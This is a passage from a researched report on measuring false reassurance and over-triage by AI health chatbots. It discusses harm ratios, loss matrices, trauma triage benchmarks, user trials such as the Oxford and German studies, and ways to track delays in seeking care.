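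This can mislead evaluators, because test sets contain far more emergencies than ordinary use does. In *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a triage test for Nigerian primary care, 100 of the 200 vignettes call for immediate referral. With that mix, B would beat A at any R above 0.75, even if we considered a missed emergency slightly less bad than a needless visit. An evaluator who calculates net benefit directly from such a set will almost always favor the more cautious system.

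The remedy is to combine the error rates from the test with the share of urgent cases among real users. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* calls for a similar correction in medical studies that deliberately include extra patients with the disease. For chatbots, the share of urgent cases is uncertain, so an evaluator should try several plausible values. The error rates for real users may also differ from those on the test vignettes.

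### The harm ratios that chatbots seem to use

Any chatbot's triage advice implies a harm ratio, even if nobody chose one. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this ratio in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They took the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study and asked several models, in separate queries, how likely each patient was to need emergency care and what the patient should do. A model that recommends the emergency department whenever its estimate exceeds about 9% is acting as if R were 10. All the models weighted missed emergencies more heavily than needless referrals, but the ratio varied widely between models and also changed with how much reasoning a model did.

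The researchers then told the models which ratio to use, for example that missing an emergency was ten times as serious as a needless referral. GPT-5.4 followed these instructions closely. Claude Fable 5 adjusted in the right direction but not enough, and GPT-5-mini hardly adjusted with its reasoning set to minimal.

ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the clear emergencies in these vignettes and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department. GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94% to 100% and sent 12% to 28% of the others. With the vignettes' mix of cases, even a model at the worse end of both ranges would have a higher net benefit than ChatGPT Health once R exceeded about 3, and few people would set R lower than that for a medical emergency. If 2% of users needed urgent care, R would have to exceed about 19.

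Yamin and colleagues attribute much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage to an unstated preference against needless referrals, and less to poor recognition of emergencies. Their results only partly support this. When they told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the product, to count a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies caught was roughly 50% higher than the product's, with no increase in needless referrals. Giving missed emergencies more weight would normally increase needless referrals too. Since it didn't, the product was probably also making poor use of what the model could recognize. The researchers acknowledge that the product caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's estimates would allow at the same rate of needless referrals. They also couldn't rerun the product, and the emergencies came from only two medical conditions.

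Most of the models in their study ranked patients well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. A patient given a 10% chance of needing emergency care might really have had a 3% or a 30% chance, so applying the threshold 1/(1 + R) to these probabilities gives the wrong advice. The researchers suggest that local clinicians review a sample of cases, and that the hospital then pick the cut-off on the model's scale that gives the least total harm at the chosen R. This works only as long as the model keeps ranking patients correctly.

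### More than two triage levels

Real triage has more levels than the two used so far, urgent and non-urgent, and being wrong by one level is usually less harmful than being wrong by three. A loss matrix accounts for this by assigning a harm value to each combination of advice and need. The matrix below uses invented values, where 1 is the harm of one needless emergency visit by someone who could have stayed home.

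| Advice | Needed self-care | Needed care within 24 to 48 hours | Needed the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Care within 24 to 48 hours | 0.3 | 0 | 20 |
| Emergency department | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The best advice for one person is the option with the lowest expected harm, found by multiplying each harm in the option's row by the probability of that need and adding the results. For a woman with an 88% chance of needing only self-care, a 10% chance of needing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and a 2% chance of needing the emergency department, the expected harm is 1.50 for self-care, 0.66 for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and 0.93 for the emergency department. She should therefore see a doctor in the next day or two. If self-care and the emergency department were the only options, R would be 50 and the threshold just under 2%, so she should go to the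 emergency department. If her chance of an emergency were 4% and her chance of needing only self-care were 86%, the emergency department would be the best choice even with all three options available.

An evaluator grades a system by adding up the harms of all its answers, again adjusting for how common each level of need is among users. Under this matrix, ChatGPT Health's asthma errors would count as 20 each instead of 50, because it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. That could be much too low for asthma and about right for a condition that worsens more slowly. Evaluators with enough cases should set the harms separately for each condition.

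Which model looks best can depend on the size and direction of the errors counted. In *ELICITED* (2026), a test based on health records, the ranking of models by under-triage changed with the number of levels an answer had to be off to count. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, an older model, had the lowest under-triage rate of any system tested, at 5.3%, but not the best overall score, which treated errors in both directions alike.

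Scoring rules often imply a loss matrix that nobody has written down. The original safety score in *IyawoBench v2.0* counts an urgent case as safe unless the model chooses the lowest of three levels, so the model isn't penalized for choosing the middle level. The new version calls this score "lenient" and keeps it as a baseline. A written matrix is easier to criticize, though it also gives people more numbers to argue over or adjust until their preferred model wins. Evaluators should therefore publish the matrix before they run the test.

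### What trauma care tolerates

American ambulance crews have faced the same trade-off for decades. They must decide quickly whether to take an injured person to a trauma center, which has specialist teams for severe injuries, or to an ordinary hospital. Newgard, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients*, give targets of at most 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage. They justify the imbalance on the grounds that seriously injured people are more likely to survive at trauma centers. In one major study, seriously injured adults treated at top-level trauma centers had 25% lower mortality after a year than those treated at other hospitals.

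The targets come from the American College of Surgeons (ACS). In 2014 it lowered the acceptable range for over-triage from 30–50% to 25–35%, according to *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*, a Swiss study. The current edition of the ACS's *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022), revised in July 2025, requires trauma centers to review their over- and under-triage rates but sets no target in that requirement. The ACS released a new edition in October 2026 that takes effect in October 2027.

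The under-triage target expresses a priority, but actual performance falls far short of it. Newgard and colleagues cite a systematic review that found 14% to 34% under-triage and 12% to 31% over-triage. The Netherlands allows 10% under-triage, and *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* notes that no inclusive trauma system in the world meets either that limit or the target while keeping over-triage acceptable.

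Someone could reasonably accept tolerances of 5% and 35% for trauma crews but reject them for chatbots, because the same pair implies a different harm ratio in each population. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) studied 281,268 injured patients in Ontario, 37,174 of them with severe injuries. If crews there had just met the American targets, they would have taken about 2.4 people to a trauma center needlessly for every severely injured person they took. If only 2% of a chatbot's users need urgent care, the same two rates would mean sending 18 people needlessly for every urgent case sent.

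In the Swiss study, researchers estimated what would happen if their hospital stopped calling out its full trauma team for every car or truck passenger in a crash. The hospital would avoid 257 needless callouts but miss 8 seriously injured patients, or about 32 callouts avoided per missed patient. Setting a stricter threshold on a measure of consciousness would avoid only 28 callouts and miss 9 patients, or about 3 per missed patient. If R is between about 3 and 32, the hospital should drop the passenger rule and keep the consciousness rule as it is, so it doesn't need to agree on an exact value of R.

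Trauma research also shows that over-triage rates can easily mislead because they depend on the choice of denominator. Among 28,494 people in Ontario, 12.3% of patients with minor injuries went straight to a trauma center, but 52.9% of the patients who arrived directly at a trauma center had minor injuries. *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan* reports 81.1% over-triage, which sounds far worse than 12.3% but appears to be calculated like the 52.9%. This calculation would hide almost all of the difference between the hypothetical chatbots, since 97.2% of the people A sends and 97.3% of the people B sends don't need to go.

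### How high should the harm ratio be?

One reason to set R high is that a death or a disabling stroke is permanent, while a needless visit usually takes up an evening. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that one catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms, and that the decisive symptom may be one the patient hasn't mentioned. Over-triage is also easier for someone else to correct, because a nurse at the hospital can send a healthy person home, but nobody examines the person who stays home with a heart attack.

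These are good reasons to set R well above 1, but not to set it as high as we like, because needless visits can hurt other patients. *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre* says that over-triage doesn't directly reduce patient safety, but that it uses up limited staff and money and can leave an area with fewer ambulances. Other patients may then wait longer for an ambulance, which can harm them. Crowding also limits how high R can be. If one in every 500 needless visits delayed another patient's care badly enough to do as much harm as a missed emergency, R could not be higher than 500, even if the needless visits did no other harm.

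Over-triage can also harm the visitors themselves. In the United States, an emergency department visit can leave an uninsured person with a bill that takes months to pay off, and that person may then avoid care the next time they need it. A message that chest tightness could be a heart attack may also frighten someone for days after a doctor has ruled it out. Neither harm is nearly as bad as a death, but B would expose 6,370 people to them to catch 180 cases.

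Users may also learn to ignore the warnings, which would defeat the purpose of setting R high. Only about 1 in 36 people whom B sends to urgent care needs it. Suppose that, because A gives urgent advice less often, 90% of the people who need urgent care and are told to seek it do so. A then gets 90 of the 200 urgent cases to care. If frequent false alarms mean that only 50% follow B's advice, B also gets 90 to care, despite its lower under-triage rate. Grading answers can't show whether chatbot users react this way, so testing it requires data on what they do.

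### Who should choose it

Companies that make chatbots shouldn't set R alone. They face lawsuits and bad press over missed emergencies but don't pay for needless visits, so they have a reason to make their products too cautious. An insurer that pays for emergency care has the opposite incentive. Yamin and colleagues argue that no ratio is right for everyone, since a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and a parent with a sick child at midnight could reasonably want different trade-offs.

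Researchers can start by estimating R from health outcomes. Suppose that a missed emergency leads to death in 1 of 100 cases, and that each death means 20 lost years of life. The average miss then means 73 lost days. If a needless visit is as bad as losing one day of life, R is 73, and B is the best of the hypothetical programs. But if a miss leads to death in only 1 of 1,000 cases, R is about 7, and neither A nor B is worth using. The result depends almost entirely on how much harm the delay does, which researchers rarely know for the mild or early emergencies that people describe to chatbots. This calculation also makes R too low because it leaves out disability.

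Including financial costs makes the estimate more complete but requires deciding whose costs to count. A public health service would include the cost of staff and beds, while a user might consider only their bill.

Patients' stated preferences are the most direct evidence about what users want. An evaluator could ask people how likely an emergency would have to be before they would go to the hospital tonight. Someone who would go at a 2% chance but not at a lower one has an R of 49. But most people can't easily tell 1% from 2%, and a 1% threshold gives an R of 99. People answering for themselves may also forget the other patients who would be waiting with them.

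A chatbot could instead ask each user how cautious to be, or state a cautious default, as Yamin and colleagues recommend. Asking allows for differences between people, but it's risky when the person already has symptoms. A man who hopes his chest pain is nothing may ask for less caution when he needs more. A stated default seems safer, perhaps one that users can make more cautious but not less.

Agreeing on a range for R is more realistic than agreeing on one number. A panel of patients, emergency doctors and the people who pay for care could set the range before anyone sees the results. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* takes this approach, though without such a panel. Its main results cover thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert, which correspond to harm ratios from 19 down to about 2.3.

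### Reporting the results

If one system has lower under-triage and lower over-triage than another, it's better at any R. Otherwise, evaluators should report both error rates, the number of cases behind each, and the range of R over which their conclusion holds. Among the four hypothetical systems, B is the best for any R between about 37 and 172 if 2% of users need urgent care. A panel that had settled on a range of 50 to 150 would therefore choose B, but one that had settled on 20 to 200 would still be divided and would have to narrow its range or ask for a better system.

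The cut-offs need margins of error too. If A and B had each been tested on 50 different emergencies, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their miss rates would run from about 24 to 56 percentage points. The R above which B beats A could be from about 26 to 62, even if the over-triage rates were known exactly.

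## Testing what users decide after reading an answer

A randomized vignette experiment can test how many people would wait to seek care because of a chatbot's answers, without putting anyone at risk. Grading the answers doesn't show this. Participants read a short case and imagine that they, or someone close to them, have the symptoms. Researchers randomly assign them to use an AI system, a search engine or nothing, and everyone then chooses a triage level. If the AI group's choices differ substantially from the other groups' choices, the difference is probably due to the AI.

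Researchers can let participants talk to the chatbot or show them a prepared answer. Live conversation is closer to ordinary use, because what people type affects the answer they get. With a prepared answer, researchers can show falsely reassuring advice to as many people as they choose, while a live chatbot may give it too rarely to study.

### The Oxford trial

Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of this kind with live chatbots. They published it in *Nature Medicine* in February and summarized it in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*. They recruited 1,298 people, chosen to resemble the UK's adult population. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a brain hemorrhage (Reuters, *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*, 2026). One described a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another described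 a new mother who was constantly exhausted and out of breath.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth could use any method they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine. Participants then named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from treating themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table combines figures from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* and Blackburn's *Bot-ched advice* (2025).

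| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| People using other methods | 47% | about 43% |

People given a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people without one, but the trial could have missed a modest effect. It produced 1,800 chatbot conversations, or about 600 per model. If the control group also gave about 600 answers, the margin of error for comparing one model with the control group would be nearly 6 percentage points either way.

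Equal accuracy also doesn't rule out false reassurance, because the chatbot users could have made more of their mistakes by choosing to stay home. To check, researchers would have to count choices of too little care and too much care, with separate counts for the scenarios that needed care. This may not require a new trial, since *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) shows that other researchers already work with the conversations.

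The control group named relevant conditions more often than the chatbot users but did no better at choosing what to do. Evaluators therefore shouldn't use how well people identify conditions to judge how well they decide about care.

### Where the information was lost

The transcripts show that accuracy fell at two stages. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the whole scenario, but in only 65% to 73% of conversations with participants. Participants then named one in at most 34.5% of their final answers, at least 30 percentage points below the rate in the chatbots' messages.

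The first loss came largely from what people typed. *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (The Star, 2026) reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to arise because participants left out important details. One person described severe stomach pains lasting an hour but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Bean says in Riddle (2026), *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*.

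Two participants with the brain hemorrhage scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room. The other described "a terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room and painkillers, with a doctor's visit if the symptoms persisted or worsened.

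Blaming the second user for this would be unfair. A terrible headache with a stiff neck is worrying even without the word "suddenly", and a doctor would have asked how quickly it started, but GPT-4o gave its advice without asking. The reply did contain safety-netting, but waiting to see whether the headache persists is dangerous for someone with a brain hemorrhage.

The second loss happened after the chatbot had mentioned a correct condition. Its replies often mixed good and bad suggestions, and participants struggled to tell them apart. Blackburn reports that by the end of the chat, people often no longer considered the right diagnosis a real possibility. A person could also read a correct warning and then discard it, and a grader who sees only the chatbot's messages would miss this.

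The researchers also tried replacing the participants with another chatbot, which is cheaper, but the models did far better with these simulated patients than with real people. A simulated patient may describe the symptoms too clearly or follow the replies too well. Exam scores were also a poor guide to how well people did with the models' help. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models did better on multiple-choice medical questions than people did when using the models.

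All three models were among the best available when the researchers ran the study in late 2024, but they are old by late 2026, and OpenAI has since retired the version of GPT-4o that was tested. OpenAI says its current models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question, which could reduce the first loss. But in the CARE-Bench test described earlier, even 2026 models usually failed to ask when they should have. No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models, so we can't assume the 43% applies to today's chatbots.

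### A symptom checker compared with a chatbot

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) got a better result with a symptom checker in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*. In March 2024, they recruited 600 people in Germany through an online panel and gave each one of 27 vignettes based on descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor, and self-care. They then saw advice from either Ada or ChatGPT, assigned at random, and chose again. The researchers had entered the symptoms, so participants saw only the results.

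| Correct level of care | Right before Ada | Right after Ada | Right before ChatGPT | Right after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Doctor, not an emergency | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Most of Ada's benefit came from helping people see that they didn't need a doctor. The percentages work out to 34 more people being right after seeing Ada's advice than before, with self-care cases accounting for 29 of the 34. In these cases, ChatGPT's advice halved the already small share of people who chose self-care.

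With Ada's advice, the number of people who chose too little care for an emergency fell from 8 to 4, and with ChatGPT's it fell from 7 to 2. Neither drop was statistically significant, and because only about 22 people in each group had an emergency vignette, the trial is too small to show that the advice is safe in emergencies.

Ada's advice could have falsely reassured at most 19 of the 179 people whose cases needed a doctor or emergency care, or just under 11%. Of the 301 people who saw the advice, 48 switched to a less urgent choice, and at least 29 of those had self-care cases, where the switch was correct. For ChatGPT, 11 people switched to a less urgent choice, so it could have falsely reassured at most about 6% of the 176 people whose cases needed care. The true numbers could be zero, since these people may have moved from the emergency department to a doctor when a doctor was the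 right choice. The study's data are public, so anyone could make the exact count.

Kopka and colleagues also conclude that people often ignored wrong advice. They report that 21 of 29 people who were right at first stayed right after Ada gave them bad advice. But the same analysis counts 170 people who started out wrong and got good advice from Ada, when only about 141 people in the Ada group started out wrong. Unless this discrepancy is explained, these counts are weak evidence that users can protect themselves from bad advice.

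The researchers also interviewed 24 people as they used Ada or ChatGPT. Some decided to see a doctor quickly because they were confused by advice that clashed with their own view or by a long list of possible causes. One participant had been fairly sure that a case wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. If this is common, a chatbot could increase needless visits even when it doesn't recommend seeing a doctor.

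### Why the two trials differ

Chatbots didn't improve overall accuracy in either trial, so the contrast between the trials is mostly between Ada and the chatbots. The chatbots probably failed to help for different reasons, though. In the Oxford trial, people left out symptoms and lost track of good suggestions. In the German trial, ChatGPT received the entire vignette, so missing details can't explain the result. Its advice mainly made people more cautious, which helped in a few emergencies but hurt in self-care cases.

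The trials also used different comparisons. The Oxford control group could search the web, while Kopka and colleagues compared people's answers before and after they saw advice. Ada might have looked less impressive if it had been compared with web search. Kopka and colleagues also couldn't rule out that some participants changed their minds simply because they were asked twice, since no group answered twice without seeing advice.

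Ada's result also depends on the mix of cases. About four in ten participants had a self-care case, and few of them judged it correctly at first, which left plenty of room for improvement. The wording of vignettes can change how often people are right without help. In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (2024), unaided people recognized 78.6% of emergencies in cases based on patients' own descriptions, compared with 67.5% in traditional vignettes. They recognized fewer self-care cases, 34.6% compared with 46.7%. An AI system tested on traditional vignettes would have more missed emergencies to correct, and could seem more useful than it would with cases in patients' own words.

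### Trust, tone and warnings

Wrong answers may be more persuasive when they don't look wrong. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, using answers that GPT-3, a much older model, had written to questions from a telemedicine site. In one experiment, 96 people rated answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them. On a five-point scale, their willingness to follow the advice averaged 4.00 for AI answers that doctors had judged accurate, 3.85 for AI answers judged less accurate, and 3.68 for answers written by doctors. The differences weren't statistically significant.

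People seemed about as ready to follow the weaker answers as the better ones, which is worrying. But the experiment doesn't show that they would delay care. Their inclination to seek medical attention averaged 3.66 after a less accurate AI answer and 3.42 after a doctor's answer, and the difference was again not significant. The less accurate answers also weren't necessarily too reassuring, and some questions had nothing to do with urgency, such as how a football player should tape his fingers.

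Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found more skepticism in *But it sounded confident*. They showed 115 people 15 short exchanges about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn, and a child's high fever. Participants' trust was about two points lower on a seven-point scale for the five answers the researchers had labeled inaccurate. Some of these were crude, such as advice to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous", which only 11% of participants thought was accurate. But 36% accepted an answer that blamed the headache on eye strain or dehydration, and 27% accepted the wrong answer about chest pain. The researchers suggest that well-known dangers such as chest pain make false reassurance easier to spot, but more participants accepted the wrong answer about chest pain than the one about heartburn.

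Hedging didn't clearly protect people either. Participants tended to rate the chatbot as confident even when its wording was tentative. They were more willing to follow the two tentative wrong answers (averaging 3.71 and 3.75 out of seven) than the three confident wrong answers (averaging between 2.44 and 2.87). Tentative wording may make bad reassurance sound more reasonable. However, the tentative answers also concerned different symptoms, so the wording may not have caused the difference.

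Disclaimers had no consistent effect. The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer, and from 41% to about 88% for answers without one. The study is only a rough guide, because everyone saw the same answers in the same order and no clinician checked which ones were accurate.

Other studies measure only trust or credibility. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, asked how credible people found advice attributed to a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on risk messages, measured trust and confidence in decisions about relying on AI. These measures can't substitute for a decision about care, because people may act on advice they don't fully trust. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style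 Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

None of these experiments measured how long people were willing to wait or tested safety-netting separately from the rest of the answer. Both would be easy to add. Researchers could ask participants how many hours or days they would wait before contacting a doctor, instead of only whether they would contact one.

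Tests of safety-netting advice should ask for a second decision, because the advice is meant to guide people if their symptoms change later. Suppose all participants read that their chest tightness is probably a strained muscle, and a random half also read that they should call an ambulance if it returns at rest. If the researchers ask for a decision immediately, both groups may choose to wait. The researchers should then tell both groups that the tightness has returned later while they are sitting still, and ask again. If the warning is useful, more people in the group that read it will choose to call an ambulance than in the group that didn't.

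### Scoring an experiment for false reassurance

To score an experiment for false reassurance, an evaluator should first set aside the cases that don't need care. In the remaining cases, each participant states a plan, uses the AI or the control method, and states a plan again. The evaluator counts the people who moved from seeking care to waiting, then subtracts the rate of the same change in the control group:

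P(switches to waiting | planned to seek care, AI) − P(switches to waiting | planned to seek care, control)

"Waiting" here means choosing any level of care less urgent than the case requires. The table gives a hypothetical result for cases that all need urgent care, with 400 people in each group.

| | AI group | Web search group |
|---|---|---|
| Planned to seek urgent care at first | 300 | 300 |
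| Of these, switched to waiting | 45 | 24 |
| Planned to wait at first | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, switched to seeking urgent care | 40 | 25 |
| Planned to wait at the end | 105 | 99 |

Among people who had planned to seek care, 15% of the AI group and 8% of the search group switched to waiting, a difference of 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 12). The AI therefore held back at least 21 people who would have sought care after a web search. The 21 is a minimum because it is reduced by any people in this group who sought care after using the AI but would have waited after a search. Among people who had planned to wait, the AI prompted 15 more to seek care than a search would have. These effects partly cancel, so an evaluator who asked only for the final plan would find 105 people waiting in the AI group and 99 in the search group, a difference of 1.5 percentage points,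 and might conclude that the AI had no effect.

Such an experiment needs far more serious cases than the German trial had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 8% to 13%, researchers would need nearly 600 people per group who initially plan to seek care. They should also include some harmless cases, or participants may guess that the hospital is always the right answer. Researchers can also use the harmless cases to measure how many needless visits the AI prompts.

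Participants must have the same options before and after reading the answer, unlike the Buoy users, who could choose "watch and wait" only after their session. Stating a plan first may also make people reluctant to change it. In the German trial, 73% of those who saw Ada's advice and 83% of those who saw ChatGPT's kept their original choice. Researchers could test for this reluctance by skipping the first question for a random part of each group and comparing their final plans with those of the rest.

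### Imagined symptoms and real ones

The participants in these experiments are not ill. Ethan Goh of Stanford University points out in The Star that people may use a chatbot differently when they ask about their own health. A participant with a hypothetical headache can't notice it getting worse or answer a follow-up question that the scenario doesn't cover. On the other hand, the scenario lists the symptoms clearly, while a person at home has to work out which sensations matter.

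Participants also have little at stake. The German participants earned €0.53 for about four minutes' work, plus €0.06 if their final answer was right. They could choose the emergency department without paying for care, spending a night in a waiting room or finding a babysitter, so they may have chosen it more readily than they would in real life. They were also about 31 years old on average, so their choices are a poor guide to how a 70-year-old with chest pain would react.

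The difference between the groups might still be about right if these problems affected both groups equally. But fear or pain could send real patients to the hospital whatever they read, which would make the effect of an answer smaller than in the experiment. The effect could also be larger, because real patients who badly want to hear that nothing is wrong could be easier to reassure. ESSENCE showed that stated plans are a poor guide to what individuals do, so a 7-point difference in plans could mean a much smaller difference in visits, or a larger one.

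## Recording whether and when users sought care

To find out whether people who plan to wait actually do, an evaluator has to follow them after they close the chat. Visits are easy to study because doctors and hospitals record them. The evaluator most needs to find people who read a reassuring answer and stay home, but they leave no such record.

### Choosing an outcome

| Outcome | What it captures | Time until results |
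|---|---|---|
| Any visit within a set window | Whether the person sought care at all | Days to weeks |
| Time to first contact | How long the person waited | Days for sudden symptoms, months for possible cancer |
| Emergency visit or admission after advice to wait | Serious illness that followed mild advice | Hours to about a month |
| Stage at diagnosis | How far a cancer had advanced | Months to years |
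| Death | The worst result of a delay | Days to years |

Counting visits within a set window is the simplest method, but it ignores how soon people went. ESSENCE, the Portuguese study of the symptom checker Ada, used a 14-day window. With that window, the man who asked a chatbot about his tight chest on Sunday and reached the hospital on Tuesday would count as having sought care. Time to first contact would show his two-day delay, so it is closer to the definition of false reassurance. It can still mislead if the first contact is with someone who can't help, such as a pharmacist who sells the man a painkiller.

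A hospital admission after advice to wait may not mean that the advice caused harm. Lewis and colleagues, who linked calls to England's NHS 111 telephone line with hospital records, found that 289,748 callers went to an emergency department within 48 hours of being told to care for themselves or seek primary care. Hospitals admitted 106,207 of them. Half of the self-care callers who went arrived within about an hour of the call, and 87% within four hours. These callers had ignored the advice, so it hardly delayed their care. The self-care group also included callers who hung up before getting any advice. A caller who followed the advice and stayed home with pneumonia for three days would not appear in the 48-hour count.

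Stage at diagnosis is useful only for cancer, and it can mislead, as the ovarian cancer blood test described earlier shows. Patients with slow-growing tumors can wait a long time and still be diagnosed at an early stage.

Death is the most serious outcome and the easiest to count accurately, but it is rare and has many causes besides false reassurance. If 1 in 10,000 users died within a month of a chat, detecting a 20% rise would require more than 4 million users in each group. The company would probably have replaced the model before the results came out. For most studies, time to first contact is the best main outcome, with admissions and deaths as a check for serious harm.

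### Measuring the wait

Cancer researchers have long tried to measure the patient interval, the time people take to seek care for a symptom. In *The Aarhus statement*, Weller, Vedsted and colleagues (2012) set out guidance after finding that researchers defined and measured such intervals inconsistently. They divide the patient interval into an appraisal interval, when the person works out what the symptom means, and a help-seeking interval, when they act on that conclusion. They recommend these terms in place of "patient delay". A chatbot could lengthen the appraisal interval by attributing the symptom to a strained muscle, or the help-seeking interval by suggesting that the person wait a few days before seeing a doctor.

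Researchers need to define both ends of the interval. The start could be the day the person noticed any bodily change, the day they saw a reason to mention it to a doctor, or the day the first alarming symptom appeared. Weller and colleagues ask researchers to report which starting point they used. The end is the first time a clinician could have begun to investigate or refer the patient, given the symptoms presented. If a man sees his doctor about a sore knee and doesn't mention his chest pain, the interval for that pain continues.

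People asked months later often misremember dates. The guidance suggests tying dates to events the person remembers, such as a birthday, and checking the date of the first visit with both the patient and the doctor. Chat logs are a better source because they record exact times and often include a remark about when the symptom began, such as "since Friday". An evaluator should measure delay from the first chat about the symptom, since the answer can't affect any earlier delay. If a woman ignores a lump for four months, asks a chatbot about it, and sees a doctor three weeks later, only those three weeks could be due to the answer.

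Weller and colleagues also recommend analyzing time as a continuous variable when studying how waits affect survival, instead of sorting patients into prompt and late groups. One reason is the "waiting time paradox", in which the sickest people often reach care fastest and still do worst. An evaluator who only compared deaths after short and long waits might therefore conclude that waiting is safe.

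### Deciding who needed care

A delay in seeking care counts as false reassurance only if the person needed care. Researchers should judge that need by what a clinician could have known at the time of the chat rather than by the final diagnosis, because a man whose chest pain turns out to be muscular may still have needed the emergency department that night.

Clinicians find it hard to ignore the outcome of a case once they know it. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes*, asked 191 Dutch doctors to rate the care described in written cases, and randomly varied the outcome. For one patient with abdominal pain, 84% of doctors rated the care adequate when they read no outcome, but only 44% did when the patient had fared badly. The outcome made no difference for a headache case with excellent care. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments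 of appropriateness of care*, found that anesthesiologists were about 30% more likely to judge identical care substandard when the injury was severe. Doctors in both studies were judging colleagues, but hindsight would probably also affect how they judge patients who decided to wait.

Appropriateness ratings are meant to avoid hindsight. Clinicians judge which level of care a case called for without seeing the AI's advice or the later outcome. The three ESSENCE doctors rated non-emergency visits this way, but Cotte and colleagues counted an emergency visit as appropriate if it was clinically justified or if the patient received something that required an emergency department, such as certain tests or an admission. Of the 95 appropriate emergency visits, 40 qualified under the second criterion, which reintroduces hindsight because it depends on what the hospital did.

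The raters agreed on 344 of 385 non-emergency cases, a kappa of about 0.85, and settled the other 41 by discussion. Those 41 are 10.6% of the cases, while Ada's report raised the share of people with an appropriate plan by only 5.2 percentage points, so settling them differently could noticeably change that result. Evaluators should report agreement before any discussion, then recalculate the main result using each rater's original judgments.

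If users never saw a doctor, evaluators can rate their chats instead of visit notes. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested an experimental Google chatbot in the Fitbit app. Doctors read the conversations with the AI's suggested diagnoses removed, listed their own, and rated whether each conversation contained enough information. The doctors judged only diagnoses, but evaluators could use the same method for triage levels. If a user had left out something important, an interviewer could ask how they had felt at the time of the chat.

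### The people who stay home

In visit records, a person who is getting sicker at home looks the same as one who has recovered. *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, another study of NHS 111 calls, found no further service use for 83% of callers told to care for themselves, and counted them all as having followed the advice. They may have followed it, but that doesn't show they were well. The study also found no service use for 34% of callers told to go to an emergency department, although NHS 111 had judged that they needed urgent care.

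ESSENCE has the same gap in its most important group, the people who dropped a planned emergency visit. Of the 37 people known to have done so, the doctors rated 29 and judged that 27 (93%) had not needed the visit. All 29 had seen a doctor at CUF, the hospital network running the study, so the 93% doesn't cover anyone who stayed home. The other eight were not rated, and any number of them could have been wrong to drop the visit. About 30 more people had planned an emergency visit, but the researchers never learned what they did.

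| People included | Share right to drop the visit if all missing cases were wrong | Share right if all missing cases were right |
|---|---|---|
| 29 with a rating | 93% (27 of 29) | 93% (27 of 29) |
| Plus 8 without a rating | 73% (27 of 37) | 95% (35 of 37) |
| Plus about 30 with unknown behavior | 40% (27 of 67) | 97% (65 of 67) |

These bounds treat the 29 ratings as correct. The figure of 30 is the 126 people who planned an emergency visit minus the 96 whose behavior is known. It is approximate because the paper takes those two numbers from slightly different groups. The last row also assumes that all 30 decided against the visit. None of them had a recorded visit at CUF, but some may have gone to a public hospital. Anyone who did would be excluded from the calculation, which would narrow the range.

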